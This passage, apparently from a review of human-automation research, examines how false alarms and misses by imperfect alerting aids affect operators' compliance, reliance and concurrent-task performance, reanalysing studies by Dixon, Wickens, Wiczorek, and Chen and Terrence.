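The operator may have lost time to false alarms. Suppose that an aid gives five alerts in a minute, two of them true, and that each takes ten seconds to investigate. An operator who puts the detection task first and investigates all five spends 50 seconds, 30 of them on false alarms. One who gives priority to the concurrent task skips some alerts and saves most of that time. With gauges, the same three false alarms would take only a few seconds in all to check, which may be why the gauge experiments showed no sign of this problem.

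Alternatively, the operator may have believed the aid too readily. When the picture is ambiguous, an alert can lead the operator to report a shadow as a vehicle. In the table above, an operator who accepts half of aid A's alerts without checking drops from 16 correct judgements to 14.2, which is worse than ignoring the aid. With aid B, the equivalent mistake is to accept half of its silences without checking. Telling operators to concentrate on finding targets should make that mistake rarer, because they then search the ground without waiting for an alert. The same instruction could thus help with a miss-prone aid and hurt with a false-alarm-prone one.

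If wasted time caused the loss, it should appear mainly in the concurrent task, whereas misplaced belief should lead to false reports by the operators themselves. Misplaced belief would be the reverse of the cry-wolf effect, with too much compliance instead of too little, and it is a particular risk where operators can't check a cue conclusively. Counts of the operators' own false reports, separated by aid and priority, would help considerably in deciding between the two explanations.

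### What false alarms do to the other task

Dixon and colleagues also report that in the 2005 version of the study, false alarms disrupted the concurrent task at least as much as misses did. They count this as further evidence that compliance and reliance are not independent.

Interruptions could produce the same result even if operators relied on the aid as much as before, and interruptions are worse when the raw data are hard to read. According to Colcombe, an interrupted person needs time to find their place again in the old task, and this tends to take longer if the task depends on memory. She cites work by Monk and colleagues in which telling people to rehearse the old task during an interruption did not help when the interruption demanded a lot of working memory. Judging whether a blurred shape is a vehicle is presumably more demanding than reading a coloured bar. A false alarm during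 target search could therefore disrupt the concurrent task more than a false gauge alert does, even for an operator who completely trusts the aid when it gives no alert.

Supervising more vehicles should add to the problem. The Illinois group had already studied one person controlling two drones in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003). *Supervising Two Versus Four UAVs with Imperfect Automation* (Levinthal and Wickens, 2005) then compared two drones with four. The aid helped with a demanding task, and its threshold was varied so that more false alarms came with fewer misses. Dixon and colleagues report "similar effects" to those in the target-search experiment, and Wickens and Colcombe list the study among those in which a higher miss rate did not produce the expected damage to the concurrent task. These summaries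 contain no figures and don't separate the results for two drones from those for four.

The number of drones could matter because each one adds alerts to check. If each drone produces one alert a minute and each alert takes ten seconds to check, the checks take a third of the operator's time with two drones and two thirds with four. Looking for targets when there are no alerts also takes longer with more drones, but the operator can choose when to do it. With four drones, two alerts may easily arrive together, and one then has to wait, however much the operator trusts the aid.

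The experiments on cockpit warnings of other aircraft produced a different pattern. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold of their alert, error on the concurrent tracking task fell from 273.7 to 244.7. That supports the model, but the comparison is between two separate groups of 12 pilots, and the reported $p$-value of .05 comes with degrees of freedom that don't fit such a comparison. With the usual degrees of freedom for two groups, the same test statistic would give a $p$-value of about .09.

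Colcombe's dissertation reports four experiments with the same kind of cockpit display and reaches the opposite conclusion. Higher false-alarm rates went with larger tracking errors and lower accuracy on a memory task. She had anticipated that false alarms could either help or harm the concurrent task. They might help if operators assume that an aid that sounds so often must miss very little, or if they stop responding to it. They might do harm by adding work or by convincing operators that the aid is altogether unreliable.

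Hard-to-read raw data should increase the work that false alarms add, because each check takes longer, and reduce general distrust of the aid, because operators discover fewer of its errors. If false alarms during target search do harm the concurrent task, lost time is therefore a more likely cause than lost reliance. Researchers can test this by measuring the concurrent task only while the aid is silent.

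## A laboratory test of whether compliance and reliance are separate

Dixon and colleagues designed an experiment around that measurement, described it in their 2006 report, and published it in the journal *Human Factors* in 2007.

The laboratory experiment used a tracking task because the drone simulator's scores were insensitive. Tracking error is measured continuously, so even short glances away from the task add to the score. Participants also encountered 32 errors of the type their aid mainly made, instead of two or three, and they monitored a gauge that took thought to read.

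### Tracking with a difficult gauge

Thirty-two undergraduates took part, eight in each of four groups, for $9 an hour plus performance bonuses. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting ball from floating to the edge of its box. A gauge sat far enough below the box that participants had to look away from the ball to read it. The researchers told participants to treat the two tasks as equally important.

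The gauge showed thousands with a bar and hundreds with a needle, so participants had to combine the two to get the value. Two numbers above the gauge gave the ideal value and the permitted deviation, and both changed on every trial. With 5,500 and 800, for example, any reading between 4,700 and 6,300 was safe. A reading outside the safe range was a failure, which participants reported by pressing a key. Dixon and colleagues concede that the gauge might be considered poorly designed, but point out that many real ones are poorly designed too.

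Participants completed 20 practice trials and 80 scored trials of 30 seconds each, and a failure occurred on half of them. Every failure or false alarm began between 5 and 12 seconds into the trial. A failure lasted until the participant reported it or the trial ended, which left at least 18 seconds to catch it. Participants could respond only once per trial and couldn't take a response back. At the end of each trial, the screen flashed green if they were right and red if they were wrong.

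One group had no aid. In the other three, a synthesised voice said "one" to signal a failure. The perfect aid announced all 40 failures and gave no false alarms. The false-alarm-prone aid also announced all 40, but gave false alarms on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The miss-prone aid announced only 8 of the 40 failures and gave no false alarms. As in the eye-tracking experiment, participants knew beforehand whether their aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

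The table gives the main results. The tracking scores cover only the seconds before any failure or false alarm on each trial, and a lower score is better.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error during silence | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Sensitivity to failures ($d'$) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all trials | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
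| Response time after true alerts | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

### Tracking while the aid was silent

Two of the tracking scores in this table are corrections. The 2006 report lists 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid, but its text says that the perfect aid may have improved tracking and later treats perfect automation as beneficial. The simplest explanation is that the two numbers were swapped in the report.

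The paper's own statistics fit an unaided score of 131 better than one of 98. Dixon and colleagues compared the unaided group with the average of the two imperfect-aid groups and got a $t$ of 2.55 ($t$ is the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty). Given the uncertainty implied by the overall test of the four groups, $t$ should be about 2.7 if the unaided score was 131 and about 3.8 if it was 98.

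Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked worst, at 243, far above both disputed numbers. Dixon and colleagues also found a difference from the perfect aid on trials with neither a failure nor an alert ($p$ < .01). Each person with the false-alarm-prone aid had only eight such trials, but the main measure, taken early in every trial, showed the same pattern.

The swap matters more for the miss-prone aid. Dixon and colleagues say that its users tracked worse than users of the perfect aid, as Meyer's theory predicts, but they don't report a separate test comparing those two groups. If the perfect-aid score was 98, a rough calculation like the one above gives a $t$ of about 2.3, which would be significant. If the score was 131, $t$ falls to about 1.4, which would not be significant. So the tracking evidence that misses lower reliance depends on correcting what looks like a misprint.

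Average tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, but the difference was not statistically reliable ($t$ = 1.32). The researchers had also dropped one participant from the miss-prone group for extremely poor tracking. Keeping that person would have raised the group's average error and narrowed the gap. The experiment therefore doesn't show which kind of error harms performance on a concurrent task more.

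### Catching failures and answering alerts

On the automated task, people using the false-alarm-prone aid had lower sensitivity and slower responses than those using the miss-prone aid ($p$ < .01 for both). They also did worse than people with no aid, whereas users of the miss-prone aid did not differ reliably from the unaided group. On average, neither imperfect aid improved any of the overall measures compared with having no aid.

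Response times after true alerts are the best measure of compliance because they exclude failures that the aid never announced. Users of the miss-prone aid took 0.37 seconds to respond and users of the perfect aid took 0.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both times are too short for someone to look down, combine a bar with a needle and compare the total with a range, so these participants must usually have pressed the key on hearing the voice, unless they were already looking at the gauge.

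The average was 1.69 seconds with the false-alarm-prone aid, so its users evidently did check. The table also gives this group an average of 1.91 seconds across all trials. This is puzzling because the aid announced every failure, so the two averages should cover the same events. The longer one may include key presses after false alarms. Both averages are far from those of the other groups.

Dixon and colleagues also measured how often participants' answers matched the aid's, counting separately the cases where the aid was right and those where it was wrong.

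| Participants agreed with | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms | – | 35% | – |
| Correct silences | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Misses | – | – | 5% |

Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid reported a failure after 35% of its false alarms, while those with the miss-prone aid overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed. Dixon and colleagues conclude that people with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge during its silences more carefully than people with the false-alarm-prone aid checked its alerts.

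The two percentages are hard to compare, though. A failure the aid missed stayed on the gauge for at least 18 seconds, so a participant who misread it once could catch it on a later look. After a false alarm, a single misreading led to a wrong answer the participant couldn't withdraw.

Dixon and colleagues treat the 35% as a sign of low compliance, because people rejected nearly two thirds of the false alarms, but it may equally be a sign of too much compliance. If the unaided participants made both kinds of mistake equally often, their $d'$ of 3.03 means that they reported a failure on only about 6% of the safe trials. The false alarms therefore seem to have led people to report failures that they would not have seen on their own. People can respond slowly and still wrongly believe an alert if they check the gauge, find it hard to read and then accept the alert.

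The percentages imply that in 80 trials, a typical user of the false-alarm-prone aid overlooked about three failures and reported about twelve that did not exist, nearly all of them after false alarms. A typical user of the miss-prone aid overlooked fewer than two failures but reported about seven nonexistent ones. The miss-prone aid reduced accuracy mainly by making people see too many failures, because someone who constantly watches a difficult gauge has more chances to misread it.

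### From the results to the claim about independence

If compliance and reliance were strictly independent, users of the false-alarm-prone aid should have tracked as well when the aid was silent as users of the perfect aid, because neither aid ever missed a failure. They tracked much worse, so some of their attention must have been elsewhere, presumably on the gauge. False alarms therefore lowered reliance as well as compliance. Strict independence also predicts that misses should not affect compliance, and they did not. Users of the miss-prone aid, whose alerts were always true, responded to alerts as fast as users of the perfect aid and accepted every one.

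The earlier gaze data had hinted at the effect of false alarms on reliance, but this experiment gave much stronger evidence.

The inference from worse tracking to lower reliance is the weakest. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always within the same seven-second window, and the safe range changed every time. Someone who expects to have to check an alert in a few seconds has good reason to read the new range in advance, no matter how much they trust the aid when it is silent. Dixon and colleagues raise this possibility. If so, tracking got worse because participants were preparing to check alerts, which is a result of low compliance.

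The agreement percentages give some support to this reading. Users of the false-alarm-prone aid accepted 92% of its correct silences and users of the perfect aid accepted 93%, so by this measure false alarms hardly affected reliance. But people who distrust a silence can check the gauge, find nothing wrong and agree with the aid. Tracking error is a better measure of checking, though it doesn't show why people checked.

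The evidence that misses do not reduce compliance is also limited, because it comes from seven people who each heard eight true alerts and knew from the instructions that they could trust the alerts. Operators who had to learn this for themselves might have hesitated more, at least at first.

Meyer may have intended a weaker claim than strict independence. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) cites him for the view that compliance and reliance are "somewhat independent responses" affected by different factors. A finding that false alarms reduced both would be compatible with this view.

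### Could one kind of trust explain both?

If compliance and reliance are not fully independent, they may both result from a single level of trust in the aid. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't exclude this. They found a single dissociation, in which one kind of error affected both measures and the other affected only one, and they cite a 1988 paper by Dunn and Kirsner on why that is not enough to rule out a single cause.

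One kind of trust could produce the pattern that Dixon and colleagues found, if the two behaviours it affects differ in how easily they change. Suppose that, on a made-up scale, trust is 10 with the perfect aid, 7 with the miss-prone aid and 3 with the false-alarm-prone aid. Suppose also that people watch the gauge more with every drop in trust, but hesitate over alerts only once trust falls below 5. Misses will then harm tracking without slowing responses to alerts, while false alarms will harm tracking and slow responses.

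A crossover, in which people comply less with one aid and rely less on the other, would be stronger evidence for two processes. If compliance and reliance both depended on a single level of trust, people should comply less with the aid they trusted less and also rely on it less.

The agreement percentages do show a crossover. People accepted 93% of true alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid and 100% from the miss-prone one. When the aid was correctly silent, they agreed with the false-alarm-prone aid 92% of the time and with the miss-prone one 82% of the time. Dixon and colleagues describe both differences as appropriate adjustments, but don't cite them as evidence against the single-process account.

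The difference in how often participants accepted silences is rather weak evidence. The report gives $p$ < .05, but the usual two-tailed test gives a value just above .05. The 92% is also based on only 64 silent trials, eight per person, on which participants made about five false reports in total. A few more false reports would have removed the crossover.

Other researchers assume that compliance and reliance involve two separate processes. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley describe research suggesting that false alarms and misses affect dependence through two independent routes, trust in signals and trust in nonsignals. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, by contrast, uses compliance and reliance only as names for observable behaviour, without implying a particular psychological cause. On that view, the distinction is useful for predicting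 what operators will do even if a single level of trust underlies both.

### Changing the aid's bias and its reliability

Dixon and colleagues used one level of imperfect reliability, 60%, and each of their aids made only one kind of error. In *The effects of automation bias on operator compliance and reliance*, Rice, Clayton and McCarley (2010) used an aid that indicated whether a target was present, and varied both its reliability and whether its errors leaned toward false alarms or misses. McCarley had also worked on the tracking experiment.

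False alarms again lowered reliance as well as compliance, which is evidence against the two being strictly independent. But false-alarm-prone aids disrupted compliance more than reliance, and miss-prone aids did the opposite. Rice reported similar results in 2009 from a study in which people searched aerial photographs for weapons with aids that were 55% to 100% reliable. In that study, misses also lowered compliance slightly, an effect Dixon and colleagues had not found.

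Each kind of error thus seems to affect mainly its own kind of dependence and, to a lesser extent, the other. Rice, Clayton and McCarley don't think the smaller effect necessarily disproves Meyer's distinction. Two separate judgements can still influence each other, as when someone who catches a colleague in one kind of mistake becomes slightly more wary of everything the colleague does.

The lopsided pattern would be the crossover that a single level of trust can't produce, but people who ignore the aid can also produce it, depending on how researchers measure agreement. If they judge every scene by eye with 80% accuracy, they will agree with 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones. They will therefore agree with 53% of all alerts from an aid that gives 10 true alerts and 8 false alarms, but with 80% from an aid that gives only true alerts. For silence, the figures are reversed. These people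 show a perfect crossover without trusting or distrusting either aid, because their own judgments differ from an aid's more often where it is more often wrong. Researchers can infer trust from agreement only if they separate the aid's right answers from its wrong ones, as Dixon and colleagues did, or compare people's answers with those they would give unaided.

### Aids that make both kinds of error

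Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), compared aided answers with unaided ones. They were also concerned that the aids in the tracking experiment were perfect in one direction, which may have exaggerated the asymmetry. Their 60 students saw a blurred grid of nine digits for two seconds and decided whether it contained a 3. In some blocks of trials, they first saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", and both were sometimes wrong.

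The researchers measured compliance as the amount by which a red cue lowered a participant's threshold for reporting a target, and reliance as the amount by which a green cue raised it. To test whether the accuracy of one colour affected responses to the other, they varied the accuracy of one and kept the other at 90%.

People complied with the red cues equally whether the green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But when the accuracy of the red cues fell from 95% to 75%, reliance on the green cues disappeared ($p$ = .004), although the green cues were as accurate as before. The asymmetry that Dixon and colleagues found can therefore also occur with an aid that makes both kinds of error. This distrust hurt the students' performance, since all four groups did worse than they would have by simply following the cues.

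Wiczorek and colleagues conclude that compliance and reliance do not express the same trust. Their results don't quite establish that, because the paper reports only how each colour's accuracy affected the response to the other colour. A single level of trust that depended mainly on the red cues would produce the same results. The paper also cites a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses lowered reliance disproportionately, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of true alerts. Reliance may simply be more fragile than compliance, as in the example with the made-up trust scale.

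Their participants also had no concurrent task, and a green cue is not quite the same as silence. The cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe had both a tracking task and aids that made both kinds of error, and pilots tracked slightly better with the setting that gave more false alarms. This contradicts the laboratory result less directly than it seems to, because lowering the cockpit aid's threshold replaced six misses with six false alarms, which raised the share of silences that were right from 71% to 82%. Pilots had a better reason to trust the silence, and this may have outweighed any distrust that the extra false alarms caused. Dixon and colleagues could detect the spillover because the two aids they compared differed only in false alarms, and silence was equally likely to be right with both.

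## Gunners who also run a robot: attentional control and error type

The experiments so far give conflicting results on whether false alarms or misses do more harm, especially to concurrent tasks. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, suggested that differences between participants might explain part of the conflict. Someone who switches easily between tasks may cope with an unreliable aid differently from someone who finds switching hard. Participants in their study worked as tank gunners while also operating a ground robot, a combination of jobs the US Army was considering at the time.

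### Could a gunner also operate a robot?

The Army planned a future tank with a three-person crew of commander, driver and gunner. The platoon would also have a robotic ground vehicle, but nobody whose main job was to operate it. In 2005, the Army researcher Mitchell used a computer model of crew workload to look for the crew member best suited to operate the robot. According to Chen's *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, the gunner seemed the best choice because the model showed that position overloaded least often. But the simulated gunner sometimes stopped doing the main job, finding and engaging enemies near the tank, to attend to the robot. Driving the robot by remote control (teleoperation) consistently overloaded the gunner.

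Chen and Joyner then tested the combination with people. Students watched one screen for targets near the tank and another for targets near the robot. They found the most targets near the tank when that was their only job, and the fewest when they also had to teleoperate the robot. Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues, in *Five Things You Should Know About Soldier*, an Army overview from December 2008, say the number fell almost linearly as the robot task became harder. Joyner, Chen and McCauley-Bell (2006), in *Robotic Control In A Multi-Task Environment*, report that performance on the robot task fell too. Students found 80% of the targets around a semi-autonomous robot when they had no other job, and 68% when they were also gunners.

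Teleoperation's one advantage was that students doing both jobs found more of the robot's targets than when the robot drove itself. Barnes and colleagues think that driving kept the students' attention on the robot's surroundings, but they consider the harm to the search for threats near the tank unacceptable.

In the next experiment, the gunner had an aid that made no errors. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *Effects Of Tactile Cueing On Concurrent Performance Of Military And Robotics Tasks*, put a belt with eight vibrators around each participant's waist, one for each of eight directions. A target directly behind the tank produced a buzz on the spine. As the gunner turned the view, the buzz moved around the body, and when it reached the navel, the target should have been on the screen. In some scenarios, a diagram of the tank also showed the target's direction.

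Twenty students did the tasks with and without cues. According to Barnes and colleagues, cueing raised the share of targets found near the tank from 52% to 84%, and the belt alone worked about as well as the belt and diagram together. Performance on the robot and communication tasks also improved, presumably because the students spent less time searching around the tank. With cues, however, they found fewer civilians there, whom the aid never cued. Chen and Terrence infer from this that the students looked at the gunner's screen less when they had the aid.

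### Three jobs and an unreliable aid

For their third experiment, the researchers made the aid unreliable. They gave half of 24 students, 20 of them men, a false-alarm-prone aid and the other half a miss-prone one. In each scenario, the false-alarm-prone aid cued all ten hostile targets and gave eight false alarms, and the miss-prone aid cued only two targets, as aids A and B did in the earlier example. Every cue came both through the belt and as a red dot on the diagram.

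After about two and a half hours of training, each student completed three 15-minute scenarios. The tank drove itself along a 4.3-kilometre route past ten hostile targets and ten civilians. The student turned the gunner's view with a joystick, fired at hostile targets and reported civilians aloud. The false-alarm-prone aid gave a cue every 50 seconds on average, while the miss-prone aid gave only two per scenario.

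The robot task changed from one scenario to the next:

- In the monitoring scenario, the robot drove itself and the student watched its video and called out any targets.
- In the semi-autonomous scenario, the robot also drove itself, but the student examined still pictures that it took at checkpoints, placed each target on a map, labelled it and sent a report.
- In the teleoperation scenario, the student drove the robot with a joystick and also mapped and reported targets.

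A third task simulated talking with the rest of the crew. Every 33 seconds, a recorded voice asked a question, such as which direction the enemy is from the robot if the enemy is to our left and the robot is to our right. Other questions tested memory for radio call signs.

The table gives the average share of targets found and of questions answered correctly.

| | False-alarm-prone: monitoring | False-alarm-prone: semi-autonomous | False-alarm-prone: teleoperation | Miss-prone: monitoring | Miss-prone: semi-autonomous | Miss-prone: teleoperation |
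|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile targets near the tank | 78% | 55% | 64% | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Civilians near the tank (never cued) | 33% | 44% | 32% | 58% | 47% | 41% |
| Targets near the robot | 91% | 64% | 77% | 91% | 74% | 64% |
| Questions answered correctly | 80% | 77% | 78% | 87% | 81% | 81% |

As in the first experiment, a demanding robot task made the gunner's job harder. Students found significantly more hostile targets while monitoring the robot than while teleoperating it or using semi-autonomous control. On a standard workload questionnaire, they rated teleoperation highest at 78, followed by semi-autonomous control at 70 and monitoring at 61.

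The share of hostile targets that students found differed much less between the two aids than the share that the aids cued. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid found between 55% and 78% of the targets, although the aid cued all of them. Those with the miss-prone aid found between 50% and 61%, although it cued only 20%. If they found both cued targets each time, they also found a little over 40% of the uncued ones.

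This experiment had no scenario without an aid, so the best available comparison is with the perfect-cueing experiment, which used the semi-autonomous and teleoperation tasks. In those two tasks, students found 52% of hostile targets with the miss-prone aid and 60% with the false-alarm-prone one. The earlier students found 52% with no cues and 84% with perfect ones. The miss-prone aid therefore seems to have been no better than having no cues. The other aid never missed a target, but its false alarms seem to have removed about three quarters of the benefit of perfect cueing. These losses are large, though comparing two different groups of students is risky.

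The theory predicts that a miss-prone aid should harm the concurrent tasks more, because the operator has to keep searching around the tank. Averaged over the three scenarios, however, students found 77% of the robot's targets with the false-alarm-prone aid and 76% with the miss-prone one. Students with the miss-prone aid did worse when teleoperating the robot, ten percentage points better when it was semi-autonomous, and no differently when monitoring it. Chen and Terrence conclude that misses harm concurrent work only when that work is demanding enough. That fits the teleoperation result but doesn't explain the better performance with the semi-autonomous robot.

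### The attentional control questionnaire

Before training, the students filled in a questionnaire by Derryberry and Reed about how well they could focus and shift attention. They rated statements such as "I can quickly switch from one task to another" as true almost never, sometimes, often or always. Other statements were about working in a noisy room, following two conversations and getting back to a task after an interruption. The total was each student's score for perceived attentional control.

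People's answers to the statements are consistent with one another (internal consistency is .88), but that doesn't show that people judge themselves accurately. Derryberry and Reed found some evidence that they do, since people with high scores were better at resisting interference in a laboratory task with conflicting spatial cues. In two earlier gunner experiments, Chen and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the score and some measures of multitasking.

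Chen and Terrence divided the students into 12 low scorers and 12 high scorers for the analysis. Splitting a sample in half loses information, because two people with nearly the same score can end up in opposite groups. Chen and Terrence also didn't balance the scores across the aids. Five low scorers and seven high scorers had the false-alarm-prone aid, and seven low scorers and five high scorers had the miss-prone one.

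### Which error harmed whom

The main finding is that the effect of the aid's error type depended on the student's score. Low scorers found more hostile targets with the false-alarm-prone aid, and high scorers found more with the miss-prone aid. This interaction was significant at the 5% level, with $F(1, 16) = 7.36$ and $p$ about .015. ($F$ is the size of an effect relative to the unexplained variation between people, and here it must exceed about 4.49 to be significant at that level.)

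If the effect is real, it could explain some of the conflicting results. False alarms would do more harm in an experiment with mostly high scorers, and misses would do more harm in one with mostly low scorers.

The group averages in Chen and Terrence's appendix make the finding look less secure. The table shows the share of hostile targets found across all three scenarios, averaged in two ways.

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
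|---|---|---|
| Low scorers, simple average | 73% | 50% |
| High scorers, simple average | 60% | 62% |
| Low scorers, adjusted for spatial ability | 83% | 49% |
| High scorers, adjusted for spatial ability | 53% | 70% |

In the simple averages, misses greatly harm low scorers, but high scorers do about equally well with both aids. The harm that false alarms do to high scorers appears only after adjustment.

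The adjustment comes from how Chen and Terrence analysed the data. They also divided students into high and low spatial ability, which made eight groups in all, and gave each group equal weight regardless of its size. The published $F$ values for spatial ability and for the interaction are in exactly the ratio this method produces.

Adjusting for spatial ability makes sense because students with high spatial ability found more targets and were unevenly spread across the groups. Five of the seven high scorers with the false-alarm-prone aid had high spatial ability, compared with one of the five with the miss-prone aid. The unadjusted averages therefore probably overstate how well high scorers did with the false-alarm-prone aid. The pattern also appears among the 12 students with low spatial ability. In that group, low scorers found 66% of targets with the false-alarm-prone aid and 48% with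 the miss-prone aid, while high scorers found 38% and 57%.

But two of the eight groups contained a single person. One of them was a student with a low attentional control score, high spatial ability and the false-alarm-prone aid, who found all 30 hostile targets. In the adjusted average, that student's score counts as much as those of the other four low scorers with the same aid combined. If the student had found 23 targets instead of 30, $F$ would have been about 4.4 and the interaction would not have been significant. Without adjustment for spatial ability, $F$ falls to about 2.2 and $p$ rises to about .16.

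There is moderate evidence that low scorers found fewer hostile targets with the miss-prone aid, but little evidence that high scorers found fewer with the false-alarm-prone aid. The difference between the aids has a $p$-value of about .02 for low scorers and about .23 for high scorers, calculated from the adjusted averages and the variation implied by the published test.

### The same pattern in the other tasks

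The interaction appeared again in the robot task ($F(1, 16) = 4.80$, $p \approx .04$). Low scorers found more of the robot's targets with the false-alarm-prone aid, while high scorers found more with the miss-prone one. Performance on the communication task showed a similar pattern, but it was not significant.

Chen and Terrence also used the civilians near the tank to estimate where students were looking. The aid never cued civilians, so a student could find them only by watching the gunner's screen. A student who doesn't trust the aid to cue every target should watch that screen more and so find more civilians. High scorers found more civilians with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone one, while low scorers found about the same number with each. Chen and Terrence infer that misses reduced reliance among high scorers but not among low scorers.

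The statistical support for this inference is weaker than Chen and Terrence report. They give $F(1, 16) = 3.60$ with $p < .05$, but the threshold for significance at that level is 4.49, and the correct $p$-value is about .08. The result would be significant only on a one-tailed test, which is hard to justify because they predicted that differences between people might matter but not which people would do worse with which aid.

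The number of civilians seen is also an imperfect substitute for eye tracking. The false-alarm-prone aid repeatedly cued students to turn the view in a particular direction. A student who followed the cues could look at the screen just as much and still see fewer civilians, because the view was pointing elsewhere. However, this effect should be strongest in people who follow the most cues. On Chen and Terrence's account those are the low scorers, but it was the high scorers who saw fewer civilians with this aid.

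The three measures that show this pattern come from the same 24 students, so they are not independent evidence for it. Each student used only one aid, so comparing the aids among high scorers means comparing five people with seven others. If those five happened to be better at doing several tasks at once, they would find more hostile targets, more civilians and more of the robot's targets, and all three interactions would appear together.

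The robot results give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Shifting attention from one screen to the other should improve one task at the expense of the other, but high scorers showed no such trade-off. With the miss-prone aid, they did better on the robot task too, even though, according to the theory, they took attention from the robot to watch the gunner's screen more. Chen and Terrence also note that ignoring false alarms did not help high scorers on the robot task, although it should have left them more time for it than people who checked every alert.

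Interruptions could still have harmed both tasks, because the false-alarm-prone aid gave eight false alarms per scenario and a buzz on the waist is hard to ignore. They explain the pattern only if they bothered high scorers more, since low scorers felt just as many buzzes and did well on the robot task.

### Trust, self-confidence or skill

Chen and Terrence explain the interaction by how much people need the aid. Low scorers find it difficult to do several things at once, so they depend on automation. They find most of the targets with a false-alarm-prone aid because they follow its cues, but they overlook many with a miss-prone aid because they also rely on it when it gives no cue. High scorers trust their own ability to multitask. They search for themselves when the aid gives no cue, which helps with a miss-prone aid. They also ignore alerts, which hurts them with a false-alarm-prone aid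 because it cues every target.

They also suggest that low scorers trusted the aid more. Barnes and colleagues state this more strongly, describing high scorers as less trusting and low scorers as too trusting. But when the students rated their trust in the aid at the end of the experiment, using statements about whether it was dependable, consistent and deceptive, Chen and Terrence found no significant difference between high and low scorers. Barnes and colleagues don't mention this result.

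The lack of a difference in the survey doesn't refute the explanation based on trust, because with 12 people in each group, a survey would usually detect only a very large difference, of more than one standard deviation. The survey also asked about the aid in general, while earlier experiments suggested that people may trust an aid's alerts and its silences to different degrees, which a single score can't separate. Still, the experiment's only direct measurement of trust doesn't support that explanation.

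Self-confidence could explain why two people who trust an aid equally use it very differently. Chen and Terrence cite Lee and Moray, who found that operators tended to take manual control when their confidence in themselves exceeded their trust in the automation, and to use the automation when it didn't. Suppose two people both rate their trust at 5 out of 10, but one rates their own multitasking at 7 and the other at 3. By this account, the first would search alone and the second would follow the aid. This fits the trust survey, but Chen and Terrence did not ask the students how confident they were in their own searching. The nearest substitute is the attentional control score, but using it would be circular, because the account is meant to explain why students with different scores used the aid differently.

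The low scorers' results have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve trust or self-confidence. The miss-prone aid left students to find eight of the ten hostile targets without help, so working with it was much like having no aid. If people with low scores are worse at searching while they do other jobs, they will find fewer targets in that situation, even if they know that a lack of alerts means little. The false-alarm-prone aid gave them the location of every target, which would make up for this weakness.

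The perfect-cueing experiment supports this explanation. Low scorers did worse than high scorers without cues, and Chen and Terrence say the gap appeared narrower with cues. This can happen without anyone relying too much on the aid.

Chen and Terrence infer over-reliance from the results of low scorers with the miss-prone aid. These gunners found fewer hostile targets as the robot task grew harder: 60% while monitoring the robot, 49% with semi-autonomous control and 40% when teleoperating. High scorers stayed at about 60% throughout. Chen and Terrence interpret the decline as growing reliance on the aid under a heavy load, although they say the sample was too small to confirm the trend. But people who are poor at multitasking would show the same decline with no aid, because they have less attention left for the search. A scenario without an aid would have separated the two explanations.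 If low scorers had also found 40% of targets unaided while teleoperating, that would have suggested that the aid's misses did not reduce the number they found.

Differences in skill can't explain why high scorers found so few targets with the false-alarm-prone aid. All ten targets came with a cue, yet these students found only 60%, or 53% after adjustment. Chen and Terrence point out that people who followed every cue should have found more than 80%, as they did with the perfect aid. High scorers evidently ignored many true alerts, answered them too late, or turned the right way and failed to spot the target. The first two would be a cry-wolf effect, but the researchers counted only the targets found and didn't report where students turned the view after an alert.

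That count also favours people who follow every alert. Someone who fires at anything in a cued direction will find many hostile targets and may also shoot civilians. Chen and Terrence's performance measures don't include wrong shots, so the low scorers who did well with the false-alarm-prone aid may also have made wrong shots. False alarms caused many such errors in the laboratory tracking experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

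The students' knowledge of the aid may also matter. In the Illinois experiments, the researchers told participants which way their aid would err. Chen and Terrence say only that the experimenter explained the nature of the aid. If students with the miss-prone aid had to discover its weakness, they could do so only by spotting hostile targets that it had not cued. Students who spent less time looking at the gunner's screen would see fewer of these targets and take longer to learn that one could be present without a cue. Low scorers might then have relied on the aid too much because they had noticed fewer of its misses.

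### Spatial ability and the choice of cue

Spatial ability predicted performance more consistently than attentional control did in these experiments. The researchers measured it with tests of comparing rotated cubes, finding a shape hidden in a pattern and working out compass directions. In the experiment with unreliable aids, students with high spatial ability found an unadjusted average of 65% of hostile targets, compared with 55% for those with low ability, and the adjusted difference was significant ($p$ = .02). In *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment*, Chen (2011) reviews all three gunner experiments and reports that spatial ability consistently predicted performance on the targeting tasks.

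With perfect cues for the gunnery task, students with low spatial ability did as well on the robot task as those with high ability. The gap between students with low and high attentional control scores narrowed too, and both results suggest that cues mostly help people who would otherwise struggle.

After the perfect-cueing experiment, 65% of students said they had relied mainly on the belt and 15% mainly on the diagram. Those who preferred the diagram tended to have lower spatial ability and to find fewer targets. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *Individual Differences In Concurrent Performance Of Military And Robotics Tasks*, report evidence that attentional control was also related to this preference.

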